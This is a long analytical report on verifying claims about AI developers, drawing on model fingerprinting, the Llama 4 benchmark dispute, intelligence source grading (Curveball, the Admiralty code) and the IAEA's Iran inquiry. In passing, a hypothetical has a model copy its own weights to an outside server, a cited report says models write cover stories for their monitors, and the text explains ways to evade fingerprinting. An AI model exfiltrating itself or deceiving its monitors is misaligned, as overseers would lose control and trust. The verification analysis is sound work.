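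A number that small rules out chance only if unrelated models behave like random ones. Zhang checked this by training four small models, using two sets of starting weights and two sets of training data. Models that shared only their data developed some similar attention patterns but no significant match overall, which is a reason for caution about fingerprints that rely on attention alone. On a public set of test cases, Zhang's method was the first to score perfectly on both measures, ahead of HonestAGI's and three others. In a comparison of 25 models, Zhang lists Pangu Pro MoE as a model of "unclear origin".

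In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) present a tool for future disputes of this kind. It combines four measurements, including HonestAGI's, into a probability that one model derives from another. They tested it on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, and on 107 unrelated pairs. It identified all 13 parents correctly and produced no false positives at its threshold of 0.90, with the highest-scoring unrelated pair reaching 0.66. Finding no errors in 107 pairs is still compatible with an actual false positive rate of almost 3%, and Bin Adil and Aamir interpret the result as "no errors at this scale".

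They also explain that the Pangu dispute went wrong because people argued for days about a score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models. Their tool prints the scores of unrelated pairs next to each result, and the most it ever reports is that the weights are "statistically consistent" with a common origin.

Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, tested four methods on the same 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. Each method could wrongly flag at most 1% of the unrelated pairs, which with 90 pairs meant none. Ritch's own method caught 58 of the related pairs, the older HuRef caught 52, and REEF, which compares the models' internal activity as they process text, caught 18. AWM caught all 60, but its developers had assembled the test cases, and it works only on models that divide text in the same way, and Pangu and Qwen divide it differently.

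Ritch thinks one of the two misses was a labelling error. The other involved a small Llama model that Meta had cut down from a larger one and then trained at length to imitate bigger models. Zhang's test did detect the link between the small model and the larger one it was cut from, so a verifier should run several methods before clearing a developer.

Adding layers to a model or retraining it heavily can make its origin harder to detect. According to the employee, Huawei's group added layers to Qwen 1.5 110B. When Bin Adil and Aamir tried their tool on SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had openly enlarged another company's model in this way, it found no match, but Zhang's method identified the reused layers. The employee also says that the group used enough computing power to disguise Pangu Pro MoE that it could have trained a similar model from scratch. Ritch compared two versions of an open research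 model that started with identical random weights and trained on nearly the same data, and by the end of training they were almost as far apart as unrelated models. A finished model probably keeps its imprint longer than random starting weights do, but after very heavy retraining, a negative result is only weak evidence that a model wasn't copied.

An accuser can also cheat by choosing the text that the analyst feeds to the models, because some fingerprints depend on it. *SELF* (2025) describes how specially chosen inputs made HuRef show a strong resemblance between Qwen1.5-7B and Meta's unrelated Llama2-7B, without any change to either model. This trick would not work on HonestAGI's statistic, which uses no inputs. For methods that do use inputs, the verifier should choose them, or fix them before seeing the models.

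### Llama 4 and the test questions

Soon after Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, an anonymous post in Chinese alleged that managers had proposed mixing benchmark questions into the last stage of training. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so a model trained on them can score well from memory. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that Meta had trained on test sets.

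Outsiders could rerun the benchmarks on the released weights, and Briefly's *Yann LeCun* reports that many who did so could not match Meta's published scores. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* notes that Al-Dahle attributed such gaps to differences between the cloud services running the model. The gaps are evidence against the anonymous post, although many readers took them as support for it. If Meta had trained the released model on the test questions, outsiders who asked it the same questions should have got the same inflated scores. The gaps suggest instead that Meta's scores came from a different set-up or a different model.

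Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a public site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It took second place. Meta's announcement did describe that version as experimental, but people could download only a different version of Maverick, which ranked far lower when the site added it.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in an interview with the Financial Times as he was leaving the company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Suppose one version scores 80 in conversation and 60 in mathematics, while another scores 65 and 75. If a company publishes 80 and 75,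 both scores are real, but neither version achieved both.

LeCun made the remark under his own name and was senior enough to have heard from the people involved. But he was describing a choice between versions of the model. The anonymous post's allegation that test questions went into the training data remains unconfirmed, although headlines about "benchmark manipulation" can give the impression that he confirmed it.

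One direct test for contamination is to give the model the first part of a benchmark question and see whether it can supply the rest nearly word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters (2026)* examines how often this test goes wrong. Models can complete many questions they have never seen because the ending follows from the beginning, for instance when the last words repeat a quantity defined earlier. The study therefore counts a completion only if models from other families fail to produce it. Given 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still completed 12% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, or about 60. Across all the lengths tried, models outside the Qwen2.5 family completed between 0.2% and 3.4%.

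A verifier could run this test on both the base version of Llama 4, which Meta also released, and the version that had gone through the last stage of training. If only the later version could complete the questions, that would fit the anonymous post. If both could, Meta may have collected the questions by accident with other web data, since they circulate widely online. If neither could, Meta might still have trained on reworded questions, which can raise scores without teaching the model the original wording. No test of the weights can show whether a manager proposed training on benchmark questions. For that, a verifier needs the list of datasets used in the last stage and the messages about it.

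### What is lost when the weights are closed

Open weights let a verifier follow up a tip without alerting the developer. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a medium-sized model from a public site, takes about two minutes and needs no special hardware. Nothing in such a download identifies a source. Copies also remain when a company withdraws a model or an accuser deletes an analysis, so researchers can use the better tests available in 2026 to re-examine the 2025 Pangu weights.

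If the weights are closed, outsiders can study only the model's answers, which are a poor guide to its origin. Ritch compared Spanner with PhyloLM, a method that infers family trees from what models write, and found that PhyloLM placed unrelated models from the same company too close together because they behave alike. A company can also make a copied model look unrelated by retraining it until it behaves differently. Outsiders also can't be sure that the model they are testing is the one that produced earlier scores, and a substitution of this kind misled people about Llama 4. If a company has not released a model in any form, as with those in the Axios reports, outsiders can't study even its answers.

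A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model and keep the weights secret. HonestAGI's fingerprint consists of four numbers per layer, a few hundred in all, and nobody could rebuild a model from them. But a dishonest developer could make the numbers up, so a verifier would need either an inspector to compute them on the company's machines or a zero-knowledge proof that they come from weights the developer has already committed to. A genuine fingerprint is useful only if the verifier can compare it with the suspected parent's. Alibaba's weights were public, so HonestAGI could make the comparison without anyone's permission. If one closed developer had copied from another, both would have to cooperate.

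## How intelligence services grade a source: Curveball and the Admiralty code

When a developer keeps a model's weights closed, a verifier may start with only a claim and a few facts about the person who reported it. Intelligence services are often in this position. They receive reports from sources they cannot name, often cannot visit the places described, and must decide how much each report is worth before anyone acts on it. Many use a two-character grade called the Admiralty code, which the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed during the Second World War and which NATO still uses.

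### A letter for the source and a number for the report

In the Admiralty code, a letter rates source reliability, or how far a source's access and record justify trusting its reports. A number rates information credibility, or how likely a particular report is to be true, judged apart from who gave it.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
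| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A source with a record of bad reports is graded E. F is for sources with no record, so it is not a worse grade than E.

The code grades the source with a letter and the information with a separate number because a reliable source can pass on a colleague's mistake, and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. A single grade of "medium" could describe an excellent source with an improbable story, or a poor source whose story other evidence supports. An analyst should ask the excellent source how they know, but with the poor source it makes more sense to work from the other evidence. Separate grades also guard against counting a source's reputation twice, which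 happens when an analyst gives a report a better number because the letter is good, and a reader then gives the report extra weight because of the letter.

Suppose a regulator receives an anonymous message about an AI company through a lawyer. The sender writes that in March an unreleased model copied part of its own weights to an outside server during a test, and that managers left this out of the incident report they gave the regulator. The lawyer confirms that the sender works for the company. The regulator has never heard from this person before.

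The letter is F because NATO's scale bases reliability on past performance, and a new source has none. The number is 3 because models have broken out of test environments before, which makes the claim plausible, but nothing confirms it. If the company that rents servers to the developer then produces records of a large unexplained transfer on the right day, the number for the copying might rise to 2. The transfer isn't evidence of what the managers did, so that allegation stays at 3. The regulator should grade the two statements separately, as F2 and F3, because a single grade would make the cover-up allegation look better supported than it is.

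The reliability letter is less useful for AI whistleblowers than for spies. Spies may report for years, but most whistleblowers come forward once, so almost all whistleblowers would get an F. That grade does not distinguish an engineer who opened the test log from an employee who heard about it from a colleague. For a one-time source, access is more informative than track record, but the code does not grade access separately. A regulator could let sources build a track record under the same pseudonym, though each further message would give the developer another chance to identify them.

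### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates, they had said only that Iraq could have them. The change was largely due to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He described laboratories on trucks that could make biological agents and move to avoid inspectors. On February 5, 2003, US secretary of state Colin Powell presented these laboratories to the UN Security Council as part of the case against Iraq. According to the National Security Archive, both major official US investigations, by the Silberman-Robb Commission and the Senate intelligence committee, found that this claim relied principally on Curveball. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no mobile laboratories, and in 2004 the CIA concluded that Curveball had made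 them up.

**Nobody on the American side had vetted Curveball.** Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* identifies German intelligence as his handler. The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, but would not let Americans question him themselves. Inspectors who receive intelligence from governments can face the same obstacle, with even less power to insist. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the agency circulated almost 100 of his reports, but its human intelligence branch saw its role as only passing them on and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether the laboratories he described were technically feasible, but not whether he had ever seen one.

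One American did meet Curveball, in May 2000, for a medical evaluation that might have shown whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but the American noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English. The Germans had given his supposed lack of English as a reason for refusing meetings.

Someone should have been clearly responsible for vetting Curveball, and should have asked for transcripts of the German interviews as soon as he became important. The CIA requested them on January 24, 2003, twelve days before Powell spoke. Detailed questions about dates might have exposed him. He said he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but his family and travel records later showed that he was not in Iraq at the time. His employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Some of this evidence was out of reach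 in Iraq before the war, which made it more important to question him directly.

**Analysts explained away the evidence against Curveball.** He described the route the trucks used at one site, but satellite images showed a wall across it. Two foreign services had pointed this out in 2001. US analysts dismissed the discrepancy, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. They also took years of unsuccessful searches as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden.

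The analysts had some reason to suspect Iraqi deception, because Iraq had concealed a large biological weapons programme around the time of the 1991 Gulf War and US agencies had underestimated it. But no search can test a claim if both finding a laboratory and not finding one count as support for it. The analysts could have avoided this problem by writing down in advance what they would expect to see if Curveball were lying. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, they asked about the wall, and he could not explain it.

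A verifier could make the same mistake with the claim in Axios' November report that models write cover stories for their monitors. If they treat suspicious transcripts as confirmation and clean ones as evidence of skilled cover stories, they can't test the claim by reading transcripts.

**The supporting sources were weak, and one was already discredited.** The October estimate attributed its claims about the laboratories to multiple sources. Curveball had provided about 100 reports on them, and three other people had provided one each. One of the three had a connection to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 labelling him a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, so analysts had to remember that the notice existed. By July they were using the report again. The October estimate and then Powell's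 speech included it. An official who knew about the notice attended the meetings that prepared the speech but did not realise that the material came from the same man.

The remedy is mostly better record-keeping. An agency can attach the warning to the original report and list every document that relies on that report, so that one entry corrects them all. A regulator that keeps AI tips in a database would need to link its records in the same way.

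**A technical confirmation probably never took place.** A CIA memo from December 2002 gave as one reason to believe Curveball that US contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, investigated and concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. Anyone who had asked for the test results would have discovered this. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible, not that Iraq had one.

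After the invasion, US-led forces found two trailers, and a CIA assessment in May 2003 presented them as probable mobile laboratories. Officials showed Curveball photographs, and he picked out components that he said resembled those he had described. His identification could not corroborate his account, because both came from him. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

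Curveball's claims were passed on without the doubts about him. In autumn 2002 a representative of the German service privately told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, and added that the service would deny this if asked officially. At a meeting on December 19, the division's staff argued that the CIA should not rely on a man it had been unable to vet. The analyst who knew the case best replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and her view prevailed.

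Accounts differ on what happened higher up. According to the Los Angeles Times, one officer recalled warning the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and an officer also recalled warning its director, George Tenet, the night before the speech. Neither man remembered being warned. McLaughlin said he would never have permitted the use of the material if he had known it came from a likely fabricator. The criticism seems to have softened when people put it in writing and as it moved up the hierarchy, so the missing check was a rule that keeps a written objection attached to the claim in every version, including the one that reaches the speaker.

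The October estimate described Curveball as "credible". The word apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy. The Admiralty code is meant to prevent this confusion. An honest grade at that point would have been something like F3, an unvetted source with a possibly true story.

### What US analysts now have to disclose

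The attacks of September 11, 2001 and the flawed Iraq estimate led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring agencies to review whether their reports properly express uncertainty, according to the National Intelligence University. Two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now set the rules.

Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts must describe what affects the quality of their sources, such as access, motivation, possible bias and the chance of deception. They must separate what a source reported from what they themselves assume, and consider other explanations. The directive also gives words for probability a fixed meaning:

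- almost no chance: 1–5%
- very unlikely: 5–20%
- unlikely: 20–45%
- roughly even chance: 45–55%
- likely: 55–80%
- very likely: 80–95%
- almost certain: 95–99%

Confidence is separate from probability and describes how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst can therefore have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

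Under Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form, rather than a later report that repeats it. The directive also strongly encourages, but does not require, a summary of all the sources together, which should identify those that matter most to the main judgements and those that meaningfully support or contradict one another. Such a summary in October 2002 would have had to disclose that nearly all the reporting on mobile laboratories came from one man whom no American had properly questioned.

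For the invented AI leak, an entry on these lines might read:

> The source is an engineer on the test team who told us that she opened the log herself on March 14. We have confirmed her job but not that she opened the log. She has not reported to us before and is in a dispute with the developer over pay. Transfer records from a server company support her account of the copying and did not come from her. We have no other evidence about the managers. The model likely copied part of its weights. We have low confidence in this judgement, because ordinary activity could also explain the transfer.

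This entry tells a reader far more than "F2" does. But if the developer obtained it, they might be able to identify the source, since the job, the date and the pay dispute together may fit only one person. Directive 206 addresses a similar risk by having agencies remove sourcing information from versions intended for the public. A regulator could do the same and keep the full entry in a restricted file, although the public would then have to trust the regulator's assessment of a source they know nothing about.

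### How much a second report adds

An example shows how much the independence of sources matters. Suppose the regulator initially gives a claim a 10% chance of being true. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 would be true and 900 false. Suppose also that an insider would report 40% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, which makes a report four times as likely if the claim is true. The regulator would then receive 40 true reports and 90 false ones, so each report would have a 40 / 130, or 31%, chance of being true.

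If a second insider learned about the matter separately and reports at the same rates, both would report the same 16 of the 100 true claims (40% of 40) and 9 of the 900 false ones (10% of 90). A claim that both report therefore has a 16 in 25, or 64%, chance of being true. A third such insider raises the chance to 88%.

The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is easier to use with odds. The regulator starts with odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies them by each report's likelihood ratio, which is the chance of receiving the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false:

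new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

| Reports received | Odds | Probability | Term in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% | very unlikely |
| One | 4 to 9 | 31% | unlikely |
| Two, independent | 16 to 9 | 64% | likely |
| Three, independent | 64 to 9 | 88% | very likely |
| Three, all repeating one origin | 4 to 9 | 31% | unlikely |

If two people only repeat what a colleague told them, they will make the same reports whether the colleague was right or wrong, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one piece of information reaches the analyst by several routes and looks like several pieces.

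US agencies were also misled over Iraq. The CIA had circulated three reports, all from a foreign intelligence service, about an alleged Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. It later concluded that the reporting came from a set of forged documents. One of the forgeries referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The United States had copies by October 2002, but it took the CIA about six months to examine them properly.

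Even partial copying between sources can seriously weaken the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second insider just repeats whatever the first one reports, and a 50% chance that they have separate knowledge. Once the first report has arrived, the second will follow 70% of the time if the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) and 55% of the time if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). The second report's likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.3, and the two reports together give the claim only a 36% probability of being true.

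Curveball's case was different, because the four sources were separate people, and the CIA found no link between Curveball and the Iraqi National Congress. But even an independent source adds no evidence if he would tell the same story whatever the facts were. With the same invented figures, four good independent sources would raise the probability to 97%, or "almost certain". Without the known fabricator it would be 88%, and without Curveball as well, 64%. Another of the four took back his account in October 2003, which leaves one source and 31%. Curveball's 100 reports would count only once in this calculation, because they all depended on his honesty.

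Nobody can measure the likelihood ratio of a real leak, and the result depends heavily on the starting probability. If that is 1% instead of 10%, three independent reports raise it to only 39%. The calculation still helps show which questions are worth asking. For the more than two dozen sources in Axios' November report, a verifier would gain more from learning how each one knew than from finding another dozen. Cryptographic methods can match reports from several insiders without identifying them, but a match does not show that the insiders learned of the matter separately.

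### Experiments on the code

The Admiralty code works as designed only if people use its two scales independently, and most of the evidence suggests that they find this hard. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier experiments. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that people who assigned codes mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 and C3, although these make up only five of the 25 codes without an F or a 6. Miron and colleagues found in 1978 that graders may use the source's reliability to help judge the report's credibility, but not the reverse.

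The two grades should often match, because reliable sources tend to provide true reports. But if graders derive the number from the letter, the number adds little information, and a reader who treats it as a separate assessment will be too sure of the report.

Officers also struggle to interpret the codes consistently. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they saw differently graded reports about two camps and chose the camp that an enemy was more likely to attack. In the other, they assigned a probability to each of the 25 codes. A captain who chose a camp with an A3 report over one with a C1 report should also have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of the cases, the two answers either conflicted or failed to show a clear preference, and the vast majority of the captains were inconsistent at least once. If the same officer can interpret "C1" in two ways, the officer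 who assigns that code and the officer who reads it may well understand it differently.

In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), intelligence analysts judged twice how likely graded information was to be accurate. Their two answers were more consistent for codes whose letter and number agree, such as A1 and E5, than for codes whose letter and number conflict, such as A5 and E1. Kelly and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, point out that the samples were small and that the scoring method may have exaggerated the effect, because it tends to show smaller errors for judgements close to 0% or 100%, which are the judgements people make about A1 and E5.

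The conflicting codes are also the ones a regulator would need most. A senior researcher with an excellent record may report something that seems improbable, and an unreliable source may send a claim that server logs confirm. The code is meant to keep the two ratings from being averaged in such cases, but analysts seem to read these codes least consistently.

Unfamiliarity with the scales may be part of the problem. Only 62% of the 74 Canadian and British analysts in Kelly and colleagues' own experiment reported knowing both of them. Training might help, but words like "usually" and "fairly" would still be vague.

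Kelly and colleagues also doubt that the two scales should be treated as fully independent, and they raise a similar objection to the official advice on probability and confidence. An analyst who thinks an event is 99% likely has little uncertainty left, so "low confidence" in that figure is close to a contradiction.

### The case for keeping it, and what could replace it

The code's defenders can point to its convenience. SANS, a company that trains security professionals, says the code let naval officers compare reports of the same observation that had arrived weeks or months apart. Its two characters fit on any message, in any language, and an officer can update the number as new evidence arrives without reopening the question of who the source is. The grade also protects the source better than a written description would, because it reveals almost nothing about them. The experiments show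 that people use the scales badly, but they don't show that people would do better without them. Without a code, an analyst may write "credible" and leave readers to guess what it means, as happened with Curveball.

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, two of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment, argued in a 2019 critique that fixed scales like this hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They proposed that evaluators give a numerical probability that the information is accurate. They also wanted the people who collect reports to work with those who analyse them, and both to review old grades as new information arrives. Working together might have helped with Curveball, since the officers who doubted him and the analysts who believed him did not properly compare their reasons until December 2002, two months after the estimate came out.

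The credibility scale has another weakness, which using a probability would partly fix. An earlier version of NATO's standard defined a 5 as information that contradicts previous reports or departs sharply from an established pattern. Under that definition, a true but surprising report would score badly, while a false one that fits what everyone already believes, as Curveball's reports did, would score well. An evaluator who has to give a probability, such as 30%, can consider surprise along with everything else, and has to state how much it matters.

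Numbers can also be wrong, and they may look more exact than the evidence behind them. But someone can check them later, because about 70% of the claims that a regulator rated at 70% should turn out to be true. An intelligence agency with thousands of old reports could do that check if it learned the truth about enough of them. A regulator that resolves a dozen AI claims a year would need a long time to learn whether its 70% ratings are accurate.

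## An inspectorate given secret intelligence: the IAEA and Iran's alleged studies

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2005 it learned of a large collection of documents that seemed to come from inside Iran and to describe work on a nuclear warhead. The IAEA had to find out whether the documents were genuine, but it was not free to give Iran copies. A regulator with a leaked file from an AI company would face the same difficulty if the file could reveal who had leaked it. Unlike the analysts who relied on Curveball, the IAEA could send inspectors and question the accused government directly. It also published much of its reasoning.

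### The file and the limits on showing it

An annex to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes what the IAEA calls the "alleged studies documentation", more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. The documents cover making "green salt" (a uranium compound that can be turned into metal or prepared for enrichment), testing high explosives, and refitting the nose of Iran's Shahab 3 missile to hold a new spherical payload.

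The press called the file "the laptop". *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009), by the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, gives a different account, based on unnamed intelligence officials. German intelligence had recruited an Iranian, who passed electronic records to his wife shortly before his arrest. She fled to Turkey and handed them to US authorities. The officials assumed her husband was dead. "Laptop" may refer only to how the United States shares secret data.

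In June 2008, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, told its governing board that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and that he did not have permission to give Iran copies. In that speech, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008), he asked for the release of documents that would not help anyone build a weapon, including those that supposedly linked the three subjects.

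Between February and May 2008 the agency shared part of the file with Iranian officials, who replied with a 117-page assessment. They confirmed some names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forged. The link between the subjects mattered most, because green salt and missile engineering look much more alarming together than apart. The agency could not demonstrate that link to Iran in May 2008 and was shown documents establishing it only later.

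### How the agency tested the file

The agency first met several times with the state that had provided the file, and asked what forensic tests the state had run and who the underlying sources were. The agency's published reports do not include the answers, so outsiders cannot check this step.

The agency's experts also checked whether the documents agreed with one another. The missile papers describe six engineering groups working through at least 14 successive designs for the payload chamber. The agency thought a file so large and complex was "not likely" to be a forgery. Its size and complexity are good evidence against a crude hoax, such as the Niger uranium papers, which carried an impossible date. They are weaker evidence against forgery by an intelligence service that employs engineers, and weaker still against someone altering a few pages of a genuine file. ElBaradei said in an interview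 with Varadarajan (2009), *Language of force is not helpful on Iran issue*, that Iran accepted a lot of the information as authentic but said it came from non-nuclear work. A forger who had real missile drawings would have needed to invent only the nuclear parts.

More than ten other states supplied material, including financial records, details of foreign travel and papers on how to manufacture explosive components. The agency wrote that this material "tends to corroborate" the file, and called its sources independent. But the annex does not name the states, and allied intelligence services often exchange reports. If several of the states had relied on the same agent, their reports together would be little stronger as evidence than a single report.

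The agency's own enquiries are easier to assess. A foreign explosives expert who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme was said to have helped Iran. The agency read his publications, interviewed him and confirmed by three separate routes that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. Iran later confirmed most of those dates, but said he had come to help make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that form in explosions. His presence in Iran is therefore well established, but not the purpose of his visit.

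Procurement records were similarly inconclusive. The agency found attempts to buy high-speed cameras, fast switches and neutron sources, all of which have uses outside weapons work. Iran admitted enquiring about one camera, but said that it wanted the camera for a conventional purpose and never bought it.

The agency treated what the missile papers would mean and whether they were real as separate questions. It asked experts from states that had not supplied the papers to work out what the payload could be. They ruled out chemical weapons and every other non-nuclear payload that might be expected to explode in the air. Iran agreed in May 2008 that the papers, if true, would describe a nuclear weapons programme, which left authenticity as the main dispute.

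In 2011 the agency judged the information "overall, credible". "Credible" is the word that misled readers about Curveball, and a reader cannot tell from "overall" which items the agency trusted least.

### Doubts inside and outside the agency

ElBaradei was never convinced by the documents from the United States. Common Dreams (2014) quotes his memoir: "No one knew if any of this was real." He told Varadarajan that *if* the information was correct, Iran had probably studied how to make a weapon, and that he had underlined the "if" three times. He explained that his inspectors were good at measuring nuclear material, but with papers they had one side's word against the other's.

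Some of his staff were more confident. In a 67-page internal draft, extracts of which were published by the Institute for Science and International Security, they wrote that the missile payload was "quite likely to be nuclear" and that they thought Iran had enough information to design a workable bomb. In *Recent Media Report on Iran*, the IAEA responded to a press story by repeating that it had "no concrete proof" of a weapons programme, past or present. Both positions are defensible, because an expert can think a file is probably genuine while the director, who has to answer for the finding, wants evidence that does not depend on the file.

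One disputed two-page document reached the agency in 2009, from Israel according to ElBaradei. It described a four-year programme to develop a neutron initiator, the part that starts a bomb's chain reaction. ElBaradei rejected it. According to a critique published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, his reasons were that it had no chain of custody, clear source, date of issue or official markings. The argument from volume did not apply, since two pages are easy to forge.

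Even so, the 2011 annex, issued under ElBaradei's successor Yukiya Amano, mentioned a four-year programme of this kind that began around 2006. It attributed the information to an unnamed state, and SIPRI's critique notes that the underlying source is unclear. By 2015 the agency had decided that one of its indicators of work on neutron sources was weaker than it had thought. It did not identify the indicator, and its overall assessment that year contained no finding on neutron sources.

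Critics also challenged the missile drawings. Gareth Porter, a journalist who argues that the whole file is a fabrication, lists eight signs of forgery. Truthout describes one dispute, over the shape of the warhead. The drawings date from March and April 2003 and show the older Shahab 3 design, but Mike Elleman, a specialist on Iranian missiles, thought Iran must have started on a new shape by 2002. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, suggested that the engineers had received their orders before the switch and could not change their work plan.

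Heinonen's explanation is possible, since secret projects often keep their teams apart. But he offered it after the discrepancy had emerged, much like the temporary wall that US analysts imagined at Curveball's site. Dated records from the missile programme could have tested it, but Iran regarded those as military secrets.

### Answering an accusation without the documents

International Business Times reported in *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged* that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to ElBaradei in September 2009 that the United States had not handed over originals because it had only forgeries. ElBaradei did not accept this, but he agreed with part of the complaint. In September 2008, in a second *Introductory Statement*, he had called on the states that supplied the documents to let him share them.

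The states presumably had reasons to refuse. Warhead drawings can help whoever receives them build one, and a complete copy might show Iran which computer it came from and who had used it. If the story of the German agent is right, it was too late for secrecy to protect him, but it could still have protected others.

Withholding copies hurts an innocent party more than a guilty one. Iran already had the originals if the documents were real, and could prepare its answers from them. But if they were forged, it needed copies to check the reference numbers, names and formats against its own records. An inspectorate that withholds the evidence should therefore read little into a vague denial. It can expect a fuller answer to questions that make sense without the document, such as why Iran needed a certain type of detonator or whether inspectors could visit a certain workshop.

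Iran also objected that a full answer would expose unrelated secrets, a complaint that Global Issues' *Nuclear Agency Demanding Iranian Missile Blueprints* (2009) traces to a letter of September 5, 2008. To show that the payload was not nuclear, Iran might have had to reveal what the missile carried. ElBaradei replied that the agency did not want to "pry" into conventional weapons and that the two sides could find an arrangement to protect those secrets. An AI developer could raise the same objection if the best way to prove its innocence were to reveal its training methods.

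The agency and Iran made more progress in 2015, when they agreed on a timetable for settling the matter. Iran first gave written explanations. The agency then sent questions on each of 12 subjects, listing the signs that worried it and reviewing what it had learned since 2011. Iran could answer these questions without having the file. Iran confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organisations involved, but still denied that they had formed a weapons programme.

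A regulator can reduce the unfairness further by using a leak only to choose where to look, and basing its finding on evidence it can show the accused. The IAEA came closest to this at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran.

### Parchin

A state told the agency in the early 2000s that Iran was testing high explosives at Parchin, possibly with nuclear material. Iran let inspectors visit twice in 2005, and they found nothing relevant in the areas they had chosen from satellite images. Later information pointed to a building at Parchin that the inspectors had not entered. Iran had supposedly installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 to contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of explosives. Such a chamber would suit tests in which explosives compress a dummy bomb core.

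The IAEA asked to see the building in February 2012 and got in on September 20, 2015. According to its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), satellite images taken in between showed that Iran had covered the building, altered its walls and roof, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area. By requesting access, the agency had shown Iran which building mattered, and Iran then had more than three and a half years to change it.

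The agency's leaders saw no chamber inside. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but environmental samples showed no trace of them. The agency concluded that its evidence did not support Iran's explanation. The samples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a renovation that could remove traces of weapons work could also remove traces of stored chemicals. The samples also contained two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency rightly thought too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

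The satellite images are better evidence. When Iran produced an aerial photograph to contest them, the agency obtained new images from different sources, one of them commercial. These supported the presence of a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000 but could not show what it was for. Robert Kelley, a former inspector who had long doubted such details of the 2011 annex, questioned the allegation in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?* (2015). The building was empty in 2015, which is consistent with his doubts but also with the removal of a chamber.

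The agency reported that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify. This finding did not depend on secret intelligence, since anyone could buy the satellite pictures. It also kept Iran from simply benefiting from the delay. An AI developer could alter a test log much faster than Iran altered a building, and satellite pictures would not show the change. A regulator would need either a commitment to the logs' contents made before the tip or a request broad enough to hide which log it wanted.

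### What the findings of 2015 rested on

| Subject | Evidence apart from the secret intelligence | Agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Iran confirmed much of the structure | A structure suited to coordinating weapons-related work existed before the end of 2003 |
| Fast detonators | Iran acknowledged developing them and showed a video of tests | Relevant to a nuclear device, with growing civilian and conventional use |
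| Chamber at Parchin | Satellite images, samples, the foreign expert's publications | Iran's explanation of the building not supported; cylinder no longer in it |
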